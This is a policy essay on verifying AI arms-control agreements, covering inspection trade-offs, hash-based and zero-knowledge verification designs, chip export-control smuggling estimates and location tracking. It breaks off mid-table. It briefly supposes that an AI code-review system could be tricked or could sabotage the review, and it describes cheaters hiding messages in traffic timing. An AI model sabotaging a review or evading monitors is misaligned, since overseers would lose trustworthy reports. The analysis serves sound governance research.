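Strengthening a weak verification regime requires giving inspectors more access, which governments often have good reasons to refuse. An inspector counting the chips in a data centre may also learn where it is, which agencies use it and how well it works. A rival could use that information in a later war or in the AI race. A government may therefore turn inspectors away even if it is keeping the agreement.

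### Too little to reassure, too much to accept

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models a bargain between a state that could secretly build weapons and a rival that wants to prevent this. If the first state refuses inspections, the rival has to rely on its own intelligence-gathering. Inspections make detection more likely, but they may also help the rival in a war or an arms race.

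An agreement with inspections has to meet two requirements. Detection must be likely enough to deter cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The inspections must not reveal so much that the rival would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement, which they call the security requirement. If no level of access meets both requirements, the two sides won't reach a deal, even though each would be better off with one.

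The table gives an invented example. The last column is the advantage that the rival would gain from what it learns, in arbitrary units.

| Access | Chance of detection | Advantage to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| None (foreign intelligence only) | 30% | 0 |
| Chip counts | 50% | 10 |
| Chip counts and workload logs | 70% | 30 |
| Full access to code and data | 90% | 60 |

Suppose a 60% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, and the rival would exploit only an advantage above 40. The two states could then agree on workload logs. But if deterrence takes an 80% chance and the rival would exploit any advantage above 20, workload logs would not reassure the monitor, and the inspected state would still refuse to share them. Full access would reassure the monitor but endanger the inspected state, while chip counts would be safe to share but would not reassure the monitor.

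So the threshold argument requires a minimum level of coverage, but secrecy limits how much states will accept. The last few percent of chips may also be the most sensitive, since a government will probably open its civilian data centres before its military ones. If a country has 40 million H100-equivalents and exempts the 2% that its armed forces and intelligence agencies use, 800,000 are left unmonitored without any smuggling. That is more than the secret project has in Plan A's scenario.

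Coe and Vaynman's model doesn't imply that verification has to be nearly complete. They find that if inspections revealed nothing useful to an enemy, a deal would always be possible and detection would never have to be certain. How likely detection has to be depends on what a cheater could gain.

They also assume that enough access would make detection certain. That is doubtful for AI, because inspectors allowed to go anywhere would still have to know which of many ordinary buildings to enter.

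### Refusing without cheating

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this largely to the danger inspections posed to Saddam Hussein, since the United States was also helping his opponents try to overthrow him. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had something to hide, which contributed to the war in 2003.

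A refusal is weak evidence of cheating if honest states often refuse too. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is cheating. If 90% of cheating states and 60% of honest states would refuse an inspection, a refusal raises that estimate only to 39%. If just 10% of honest states would refuse, a refusal raises it to 79%. Inspections that protect secrets would give honest states less reason to refuse, so a refusal would be stronger evidence of cheating.

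In the talks on intermediate-range missiles, the superpowers made inspections acceptable by reducing what inspectors could see. The United States gave up its demand for inspections at any time and place, and instead proposed intrusive inspections at a single missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type, but not how the permitted ones worked. Accepting this lower coverage helped make the treaty possible.

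It is hard to tell from history how often states really refused access to protect secrets, because a government that plans to cheat can give the same reason. The evidence for Iraq is unusually direct, because in captured recordings Saddam and senior officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime.

### Where do AI data centres fit?

The technology partly determines how much inspectors have to see and how much else they learn. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 military technologies on two scales. *Distinguishability* is how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, which depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it between uses. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and civilian industry use it. Inspectors need more access when military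 and civilian uses look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: agreements with little or no inspection |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Production of nuclear fuel: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since about 1970: almost no agreements |

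The same plant can make nuclear fuel for a power station and for a bomb. States still let inspectors in, partly because a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies whose civilian and military uses are just as hard to tell apart, but where inspections would reveal much more. The only agreement in that zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which is barely verified.

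They expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, because a system's code may be the only evidence of whether it is military, and because AI will spread through both armies and economies. This is an extrapolation, since AI is not one of their 24 technologies and only five of those are in the dead zone. How easily military and civilian versions of a technology can be told apart, and how widely it is used, can also change. Until about 1970, military and civilian satellites were easy to tell apart and satellites had few uses. Long-range missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets at around the same time.

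Daley puts large AI data centres between missile silos and biotechnology. They are big and visible like silos, but a single cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who checks the size of a training run could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading AI company organises its work.

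The answer depends on which kind of coverage an agreement needs. Data centres are fairly easy to recognise but have many uses, so for coverage of sites and chips they are closest to warships in the table. But chips would need more inspection than warships, because nobody can count them from outside a building. For coverage of uses, data centres are in the dead zone, because forbidden training and permitted work can run on the same machines and the operator can switch between them quickly. An agreement that only limits the number of chips is therefore easier for governments to accept than one that regulates their use.

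Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, states could regulate behaviour instead of capabilities. Monitors would watch for harmful actions, such as an attack, and wouldn't need to see inside the systems. But other states could respond only after the damage was done. This approach might suit rules on how armies use AI, but not a halt.

### Better analysis can reveal more secrets

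AI tools could help monitors find violations in satellite images and other data collected without entering a building. Daley warns that the same tools can also reveal more than a state meant to disclose in the data it hands over. Suppose a data centre reports only its total computing each week. A jump that lasts three months probably means a large training run. A rival that compared the dates with job advertisements and electricity use might work out when the next model was due. It could also store the reports and reanalyse them years later with better tools.

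Daley expects governments to respond by sharing less. The other side would then doubt compliance more and ask for more access, and legislators who oppose the agreement could use those doubts to demand a higher standard of proof. More intrusive monitoring would increase the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

Coe and Vaynman, by contrast, list better sensors among the things that make arms control easier. Both views can be right, because they concern different data. Tools that extract more from satellite images improve detection without any new access, even if a state rejects the agreement, whereas tools that extract more from inspectors' reports make each report riskier to hand over. Harack and colleagues add that if a rival's intelligence service already knew everything an inspection might reveal, the inspection would expose no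 further secrets.

### Separating proof from secrets

Daley wants monitoring systems to have "filterability", meaning that monitors can learn whether a state is complying without learning its secrets, and the inspected state can check what they collected, kept and passed on. This is hard because small disclosures add up. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so a million answers carry at most 125 kilobytes. That is far too little to copy a large AI model, but it could be enough to reveal a company's timetable.

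Daley therefore wants experts to test how much information leaks when monitors ask many questions and combine the answers with other data. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he stresses that these results don't show a whole verification regime could keep its secrets from a hostile state.

Commercial AI services have a similar problem. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI system that reviews private data automatically and passes on only a fixed set of safety signals. The paper warns that even controlled outputs may reveal more than intended and argues that users should be able to inspect each disclosure.

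### A jointly trusted data centre

Harack and colleagues, at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose a way to check secret work without showing it to the other side. The inspected data centre would record its work and give the verifier a *hash* of each record, which is a short code calculated from the data. The hash doesn't reveal the data, but it no longer matches if anyone changes them. The verifier would later choose some records, and the owner would send the originals to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and secured together. Computers there would check the records against their hashes and against the rules, and only the results would leave the building.

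The hashes could come from the imperfect security features already in some leading AI chips, or from separate devices in the network. Harack and colleagues expect any new chip features to take several years to spread. Separate devices might take only several months of focused effort to design, build and install, but the researchers say the difficulty and cost of using them on a large scale are still unclear. In 2025 they also listed a realistic plan for the neutral data centre as research still to be done.

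A neutral data centre does much the same job as an independent inspectorate. Coe and Vaynman point out that an inspectorate can resolve the conflict between transparency and security only if both sides trust it to be impartial and to keep spies out. Each side could examine the data centre's code, which it can't do with an inspector's motives, but both would still have to trust the centre's guards and technicians.

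The parties could also delay the checks until the secrets had lost some of their value. Harack and colleagues treat the length of this delay as something to negotiate. A long delay would mean detecting violations later.

### Hashes and mathematical proofs

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) give a detailed design for the network device in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The device would hash all traffic between a data centre and the outside world, without needing any processor that both sides trust. A passive optical splitter would give the owner a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the owner could confirm that only hashes were leaving. The device would also change the timing and some technical details of the traffic, because a cheater might hide a message in them.

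The verifier could then check a small random sample of the records. If 0.1% of them are false, checking 3,200 gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are in total. So protecting secrets doesn't require accepting weak detection at declared sites.

The device would make it hard to send out the results of secret work, but it wouldn't directly prevent the work. Guards would also have to keep data from leaving by another route, and the owner would have to store the original data for as long as the agreement required. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months. Such a device would show whether the design works, but not whether it could resist a determined intelligence agency.

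*Zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data, might eventually replace some of the trusted equipment. An operator could, for example, prove that a recorded training run used less than 10^24 FLOP. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats such proofs as a plan B, to use "if and when they mature". Its plan A is to test records on isolated computers inside the inspected facility, so that confidential data never leave it, even in encrypted form. Neither plan shows that the records are complete, so the verifier would still need network devices or chip features to establish that.

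### Letting inspectors in on conditions

Some checks need people on site. Under *managed access*, inspectors may enter a facility, but the host can limit what they see. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a right to short-notice inspections of any facility in another member country. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that the host has no right to refuse such an inspection, but that no state has ever requested one. The convention's managed-access rules let a host cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still examine a lot, but at a data centre the same measures could hide most of what they came to see.

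Scher suggests that an AI system could read a developer's code and report only possible violations, such as a new training method, without showing the code to human inspectors. Companies already use similar tools to find bugs and security flaws. Verifiers would still have to confirm that the system had reviewed all the code, that nobody had tricked it, and that it was not sabotaging the review.

To make inspections less risky, Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from other sensitive sites, such as those with advanced military hardware. They also suggest research into data centres in shipping containers, for armed forces that won't reveal where their chips are. Built-in equipment would monitor the chips while the owner moved the containers to secret locations.

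Managed access may work better in a search for hidden clusters. To rule out a large cluster in a military building, inspectors would mainly need to see the power supply and cooling, and the host could cover almost everything else. A one-megawatt supply can run only about 700 H100s. But 79 H100s could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP within a year, and they would need only about 110 kilowatts, as much as many ordinary buildings use. To rule out a cluster that small, inspectors would have to search the rooms, where the host has far more to hide.

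## What has leaky enforcement of chip export controls achieved?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Unlike inspections, these controls don't need the consent of the country they target, but traders have still smuggled large numbers of chips past them. The controls are the largest real test so far of partial coverage of AI hardware, although they aim to slow China down, whereas verification under a treaty would aim to reassure its members.

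### The rules in late 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence. After BIS tightened its original limits in October 2023, Nvidia developed a weaker chip, the H20, that complied with the new ones. Epoch AI reports that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before BIS began requiring a licence for them in April 2025. The US government lifted that restriction in July, but the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports.

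In January 2026 BIS began to consider exports of a stronger chip, the H200, case by case instead of presuming refusal. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: shipments to China could not exceed half of what American customers received, independent testers in the United States had to check the chips, and the US government charged a 25% tariff on chips that passed through the country. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* cites a CNAS estimate that the cap would allow 900,000 H200-equivalents. An H200 has about the same maximum computing power as an H100, so exports at the cap would have increased China's stock of roughly two million H100-equivalents by nearly half.

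Many of these chips never arrived. Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026. Nvidia then stopped shipping them, without giving a reason, after selling $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in one quarter. According to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, Washington still bans exports of the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips to China.

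### How many chips got through?

Smuggling looked like a minor problem when CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly the low thousands, would reach China that year. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers who mentioned their stock had about 1,200 chips per listing for complete servers and 400 for separate cards. This implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. It estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% range from 20,000 to 800,000.

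Epoch AI later made two estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China, one from the export side and one from the Chinese side. For the first, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. This gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave a median of 700,000. Combining the two estimates gave 660,000.

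| H100-equivalents smuggled, with 90% range | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Total through 2025 | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

These estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its model of the Chinese market from CNAS. Their agreement is therefore only weak evidence that any of them is right.

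The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling has gone undetected. Public allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Assuming they are all true, the total would be about 350,000 if they cover 80% of the smuggling, or 2.8 million if they cover only 10%. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips. Epoch AI considers rates across this range and takes 25% as its median, partly because investigators detect about that share of tax evasion.

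### What have the prosecutions established?

Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged total. In March 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to divert American servers to China. The servers were worth about $2.5 billion, which Epoch AI converts to 141,000 H100-equivalents. One of the men has since pleaded guilty, so it is hard to doubt there was a scheme. Its size is less certain, because the indictment explicitly claims only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, in April and May 2025.

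The other large case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it checked the company's data centres. The missing 50,000 would have about as much computing power as 111,000 H100s, since most seem to have been newer models. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to a Senate committee that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips to China, but said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

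Other cases are much smaller. One plea deal covers 1,776 H100s that probably reached China. In October 2026, the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced charges against the owner of a technology company. At the average price in the Super Micro case, $300 million would buy nearly 10,000 chips. Court cases have shown that large-scale smuggling happens, but most of the estimated total depends on unproven allegations and assumptions about what investigators missed.

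Enforcement was also slow in these cases. The Super Micro scheme allegedly began around October 2023, 29 months before the charges. American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, but the Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist only in November 2026. Raj reports in *Explained* that Nvidia had stopped selling to it in June 2025. By the estimates used earlier, 141,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run the size of 2026's largest in less than four months.

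BIS has few resources and no jurisdiction in China, as *Regulations and implications* points out, so it has to do most of its checking in other countries. Even there, it can be fooled. When a Commerce Department officer came to inspect some of the Super Micro servers in December 2025, the smugglers had already sent them to China. The indictment alleges that the smugglers had put dummy servers in their place, according to The Indian Express article *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

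A bill the Senate passed in 2026 would help BIS by paying informants. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that whistleblowers would receive 10% to 30% of any fines resulting from their information, and that BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Because violators' fines would fund the rewards, the programme could grow without a larger budget for BIS.

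### Chips that never had to be smuggled

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could also avoid the controls by renting chips in another country. BIS had advised that its rules didn't cover the service of providing computing power, because the provider didn't send the customer any hardware, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a new rule that partly closes this gap. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives a company with its headquarters or parent company in China more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the limit is equal to about 750 H100s.

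The rule counts linked data centres together, so a customer can't avoid it by splitting a job among them. It also applies to chips already installed abroad if their owner later rents them to such a customer. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that exporters must keep records of how data centres check who owns their customers, and must resolve any refusal to provide this information before shipping. The rule separately requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the US government considers likely smuggling routes. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they report their shipments monthly.

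Renting may have been a bigger gap than smuggling. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the new rules could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in a year (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026). The two largest smuggling cases together involve about $4.2 billion. The comparison is rough, because the forecast covers every sale the new rules might prevent, and Nvidia expects other customers to buy the chips anyway. Estimates of smuggling leave out rented chips, so they understate the computing power Chinese companies could use.

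### What did the controls do despite the leaks?

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China, which is about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's. These shares imply a world total of 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which China had about 9%. IFP estimates that the United States had about 75%, roughly eight times China's share.

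It is uncertain how much of this difference comes from the controls, because nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought in an open market. But the controls clearly made computing power more expensive. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. One dealer reportedly charged $103 million for hardware worth about $50 million, and another $230 million for hardware worth $180 million. Buyers would be unlikely to pay such mark-ups if they could get enough chips legally.

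Legal chips could be an even worse bargain. The $18 billion that China spent on H20s bought only about 220,000 H100-equivalents, or about $82,000 for each. The servers in the Super Micro case cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent before any smuggler's mark-up. A budget of $1 billion would therefore buy:

| Way of buying | H100-equivalents for $1 billion |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted servers at the manufacturer's price | 56,000 |
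| The same servers at twice the price, from a smuggler | 28,000 |
| Legal H20s | 12,000 |

The comparison somewhat understates the H20's usefulness, because the chip runs trained models better than its raw speed suggests. It still shows why smuggled chips were attractive even at double the price.

The controls seem to have restricted China's hardware much more than they have delayed its best models. Scher and colleagues put the nearest Chinese company only about six months behind the American leaders. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, an eightfold shortage of computing power would by itself put a developer nearly two years behind. For the same shortage to cause only a six-month gap, efficiency would have to improve about 60-fold a year, which is the top of MIRI's range for catch-up progress. Chinese companies can copy published methods and rent chips abroad, and a country's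 total computing power is a poor guide to how much its best company has.

Smuggling may have helped keep that gap small. A congressional committee concluded that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its model, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. If so, the chips reached one of the developers it was most important to slow. Leaky controls may not slow all companies equally, because those with the most money and the best connections are likely to get the smuggled chips.

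### Did the controls speed up China's chip industry?

Nvidia and AMD say that tighter controls risk speeding up China's efforts to make its own chips. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told reporters in December 2025 that the restrictions had not slowed China's progress in AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). Both companies have a strong commercial reason to hold this view because they want to sell to China, but there is some evidence for it. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) reports that shares in the Chinese chip designer Moore Threads rose 500% when they started trading, after it raised $1.13 billion. Shares in another, Cambricon, had risen 144% in a year.

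Share prices reflect the profits investors expect rather than the number of chips these companies make, and a company without foreign competitors can earn a lot from mediocre chips. Even on generous assumptions, the Council on Foreign Relations expected Huawei's output to fall further behind Nvidia's by 2027. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that separate controls on chipmaking equipment make mass production more expensive in China, and that software for Chinese chips is unreliable and badly documented. It predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years.

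Beijing's reluctance to accept H200s is probably the best evidence for Nvidia's side. If Beijing only wanted as much computing power as possible, it would have let in the 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong, nearly as many as smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025. It seems willing to accept a shortage now so that its own chipmakers have customers. Beijing may have learned from the controls not to depend on American suppliers, although it might have reached the same conclusion without them.

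If Nvidia is right, the controls help verification of a future agreement by concentrating computing power in fewer countries, but they also push China towards chips that don't appear in Nvidia's sales records, which makes foreign monitors more dependent on access to Chinese factories.

### Stopping chips and counting them

Export controls are a policy of *denial*, meaning they aim to keep hardware away from a rival. Each chip they stop leaves the rival with a little less computing power, even if no one knows how many others got through. Members of an agreement do need to know how many got through, because they need assurance that the other members are complying.

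Suppose China tries to buy a million restricted chips. One set of controls stops 900,000 of them but leaves no record of the rest, and the evidence afterwards is consistent with anywhere from 20,000 to 500,000 chips getting through. A second system stops none of them but records where every chip goes. Washington would prefer the controls for slowing China, but the records would be much more useful for confirming that China was keeping to a limit, even though China would have ten times as many chips.

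Epoch AI's estimate is a real example of the same problem. Its 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a gap of 1.3 million, which is more than twice the size of the secret project in Plan A's scenario. At either end, China had only a small share of the world's chips, and the controls could count as a partial success. But an agreement that could tolerate 100,000 hidden chips would need far more precise information.

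The new limit on rented chips also suits denial much better than assurance. A Chinese company with 750 H100s would need more than 50 years to match the largest training run of 2026, so the limit would keep it well away from the frontier. But the same chips could pass the 10^24 FLOP cap in MIRI's proposed halt in about 39 days, so a company could rent enough computing power to violate the halt without anyone in the supply chain needing a licence.

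Smuggling of restricted chips shows that traders will move hundreds of thousands of them if the profit is high enough and the importing country doesn't stop them. People who doubt that an AI agreement could work often cite this record, but it is a poor guide to how many chips a treaty would miss. A treaty might miss fewer, because selling restricted chips isn't illegal in China, so dealers could advertise them online, and a Chinese government that had signed a treaty could shut that market down. It might also miss more, because journalists and researchers found the dealers through their search for customers. A secret state project would have no need to advertise and could be much harder to find.

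### Could chips report where they are?

Location checks, which time a chip's replies to trusted servers, would provide some of the missing information. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,000 km away. From a server in Singapore, a round trip to Kuala Lumpur takes at least 3 milliseconds and one to Shenzhen at least 26. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so a chip in Shenzhen could not reply quickly enough to seem to be in Malaysia. The smuggler would need another device near the server to reply using a stolen copy of the chip's secret key.

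A chip that doesn't respond to a check may have been moved, or it may be broken or switched off. Daily checks could still have alerted Nvidia to a possible problem at Megaspeed much sooner. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips had stopped responding from Malaysia, Nvidia would have known within days to ask where they were.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, publicly called requirements to track chips "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes Bill Foster, a member of Congress, as saying that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia didn't confirm this. Shortly afterwards, it announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States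 would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations so that the US government can audit them. This announcement is better evidence that tracking is feasible than a private remark, although nobody has yet shown how well the software works when a customer tries to trick it.

Foster is a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, which would make some form of checking compulsory. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips exported to or transferred within another country. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that location signals are only one option and that periodic inspections would also satisfy the law. Rehman worries that owners could prepare for inspections held at regular intervals, and the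 dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest this worry is justified. The requirement would also do little about chips that smugglers had already taken to China.

As of early December 2026, the act was not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The bill would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad, and the Match Act, which would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.

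### What could cooperating states see?

American officials can follow a chip to Malaysia, but after that they depend on what its buyer and the Malaysian government tell them. If the exporting and importing countries both shared their records, a missing shipment would be easier to notice. In public trade statistics cited in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Some of the difference could have innocent causes, since countries may classify the same goods differently.

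Customs officers could settle many of these cases by recording serial numbers. If Malaysia reported that a batch of servers had stayed in the country and China reported that the same servers had arrived in China, inspectors would know which company to question. Malaysia has already said its data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. A treaty could require this of every member and give all members the right to compare the figures.

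Cooperation would make the most difference inside China. BIS has no authority to count chips in Chinese data centres, but a treaty could let inspectors in. It could also protect owners who declared smuggled chips. A Chinese company that bought them has broken no Chinese law, but it has good reason to hide them from the US government because it could lose access to American suppliers. With an amnesty, many owners might prefer to register their chips and keep using them openly. Inspectors could then compare the serial numbers with Nvidia's records to find out which sales had been diverted.

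An amnesty would not persuade a government that intended to cheat. Smuggled chips would make an ideal secret stock for such a government because nobody outside the country knows how many there are. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had between 1.5 million and 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If Beijing declared 1.5 million, Washington could not tell from these figures whether the declaration was complete or left out as many as 1.3 million. The parties would have to reduce that uncertainty with inspections and the smugglers' records before they could rely on the declaration.

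## Which AI agreements can tolerate gaps?

An AI agreement can tolerate gaps in verification if a single undetected violation does little damage. If a country fails to report an accident at one of its AI companies, other countries miss the chance to learn from that accident. If it secretly builds a superintelligent system during a worldwide halt, the rest of the agreement may no longer matter. Most proposals fall between these two cases.

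| Agreement | Cost of one undetected violation | Coverage that matters most | How much it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of incident reports | One missed warning | States | No minimum |
| Advance warning of large training runs | A surprise and a hurried response | Sites, and uses at the largest ones | Most large data centres |
| Safety rules for declared frontier models | One unsafe model in use | Uses | Nearly all frontier models, little else |
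| Shared cap on training | A lead over rivals that obey | Chips and uses | About 96% to 99.96% of chips, depending on the cap |
| Halt to work towards superintelligence | Possibly a catastrophe for everyone | All four | Close to 100%, and more each year |

The percentages for the cap come from a calculation below. The other levels are rough judgements.

### Incident reports

An agreement to report serious AI incidents can tolerate gaps because its benefit rises steadily with the number of reports, with no threshold to reach. If China had 20 such incidents in a year and told the United States about 12, American officials would learn of 12 problems they might otherwise have missed. The eight missing reports wouldn't make those 12 any less useful.

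Countries also have selfish reasons to report. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's computers, Beijing might take it for an attack. A quick call could prevent retaliation, so Washington would want to make one whether or not anyone was monitoring its data centres.

False reports are a bigger problem than missing ones. A government could describe a deliberate attack as an accident, so the victim would want records of what the system did in that incident, which a count of the country's chips would not provide. A government could also report only its harmless incidents to make its AI industry look safe, so the other side should treat the reports as warnings and not as statistics.

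Harack and colleagues judge that states can already verify agreements to share knowledge of AI risks, if the sender can accept the risk that the recipient will misuse that knowledge. A description of how a model got past its safeguards could help engineers fix the flaw or exploit it. The risk of misuse may limit what countries share more than any difficulty in detecting omissions does.

### Advance warning of large training runs

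A War on the Rocks article proposes a more demanding agreement. The United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a certain size on the chips the agreement covers. Such a run would be illegal unless its developer had declared it and monitors were watching, but the agreement would not cap the size of training runs.

National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical body run by both countries would receive a narrow selection of these records and compare them with chip inventories and other evidence. If the body found a mismatch, it could request managed access. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow. They would also need help from other countries that host chips or rent out computing power.

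Partial coverage would be useful in an agreement that gives governments advance notice of large training runs. Suppose China carries out ten such runs a year and American intelligence now learns of four in advance. If the agreement raised that to eight, surprises would fall from six to two, and the United States would avoid four hurried and expensive responses.

Large runs are also among the easier violations to find. If the declaration threshold is 10^26 FLOP, a run at that threshold needs about 32,000 H100s for three months and about 44 megawatts of power. A cheater could use 8,000 chips for a year instead, but would have to hide the run for four times as long. Monitors could concentrate on large data centres and leave small ones to intelligence agencies.

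A state would also gain little by cheating, since it is still allowed to carry out a run that it declares. If secrecy is worth a quarter of what the state would lose by getting caught, the deterrence condition requires only a 20% chance of detection.

All this depends on a small, temporary lead not becoming permanent. According to War on the Rocks, the bargain makes sense if both sides expect development to continue, neither expects such a lead to bring a lasting monopoly, and the drawbacks of an emergency effort to catch up would outweigh the benefits of concealment. If a large enough lead is decisive, the state that is behind may still want warnings, but the leader, which at present is probably the United States, has no reason to give them.

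If one hidden run could decide the contest, the same treaty with the same inspectors would need nearly complete coverage. Whether the treaty can tolerate gaps therefore depends on what governments believe about AI as well as on what they sign.

Even full compliance wouldn't prevent every surprise, because better algorithms make small, undeclared runs more capable. If efficiency triples each year, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 10^25 within two years to cover equally capable models.

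### Safety rules and shared caps

States could agree to make developers test frontier models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. Only a few companies make such models, so monitors could ignore most of the world's chips. But they would need to check nearly every frontier model, because one unsafe release could do harm worldwide.

Verifiers would also have to establish that the tested model is the one customers use. Scher and Thiergart suggest running tests in a sealed part of the chip, where only software that both sides have approved can run and neither side can see the other's secrets. The verifier could then confirm that the tested code and model files match the ones in use. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of this soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

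A harder problem is that the tests may not work. Scher and Thiergart warn that verifiers may be unable to establish many important properties of AI systems, even with secure hardware and the right model, because the science of testing is still young. Inspectors could therefore check every frontier model and still approve a dangerous one.

Rules about how companies use a finished model face another difficulty, because monitors would have to know about every copy. Scher and Thiergart propose using strong security to keep the model's files inside one data centre and watching that data centre closely. This can't work for models that anyone can download.

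Under a shared cap on training, the coverage needed depends heavily on how high the cap is. Suppose the world has 200 million H100-equivalents, as in Plan A's projection for 2029, and monitors want to leave too few chips unmonitored for anyone to exceed the cap within a year.

| Cap on a training run | Hidden chips needed to reach it in a year | Coverage of chips needed |
|---|---|---|
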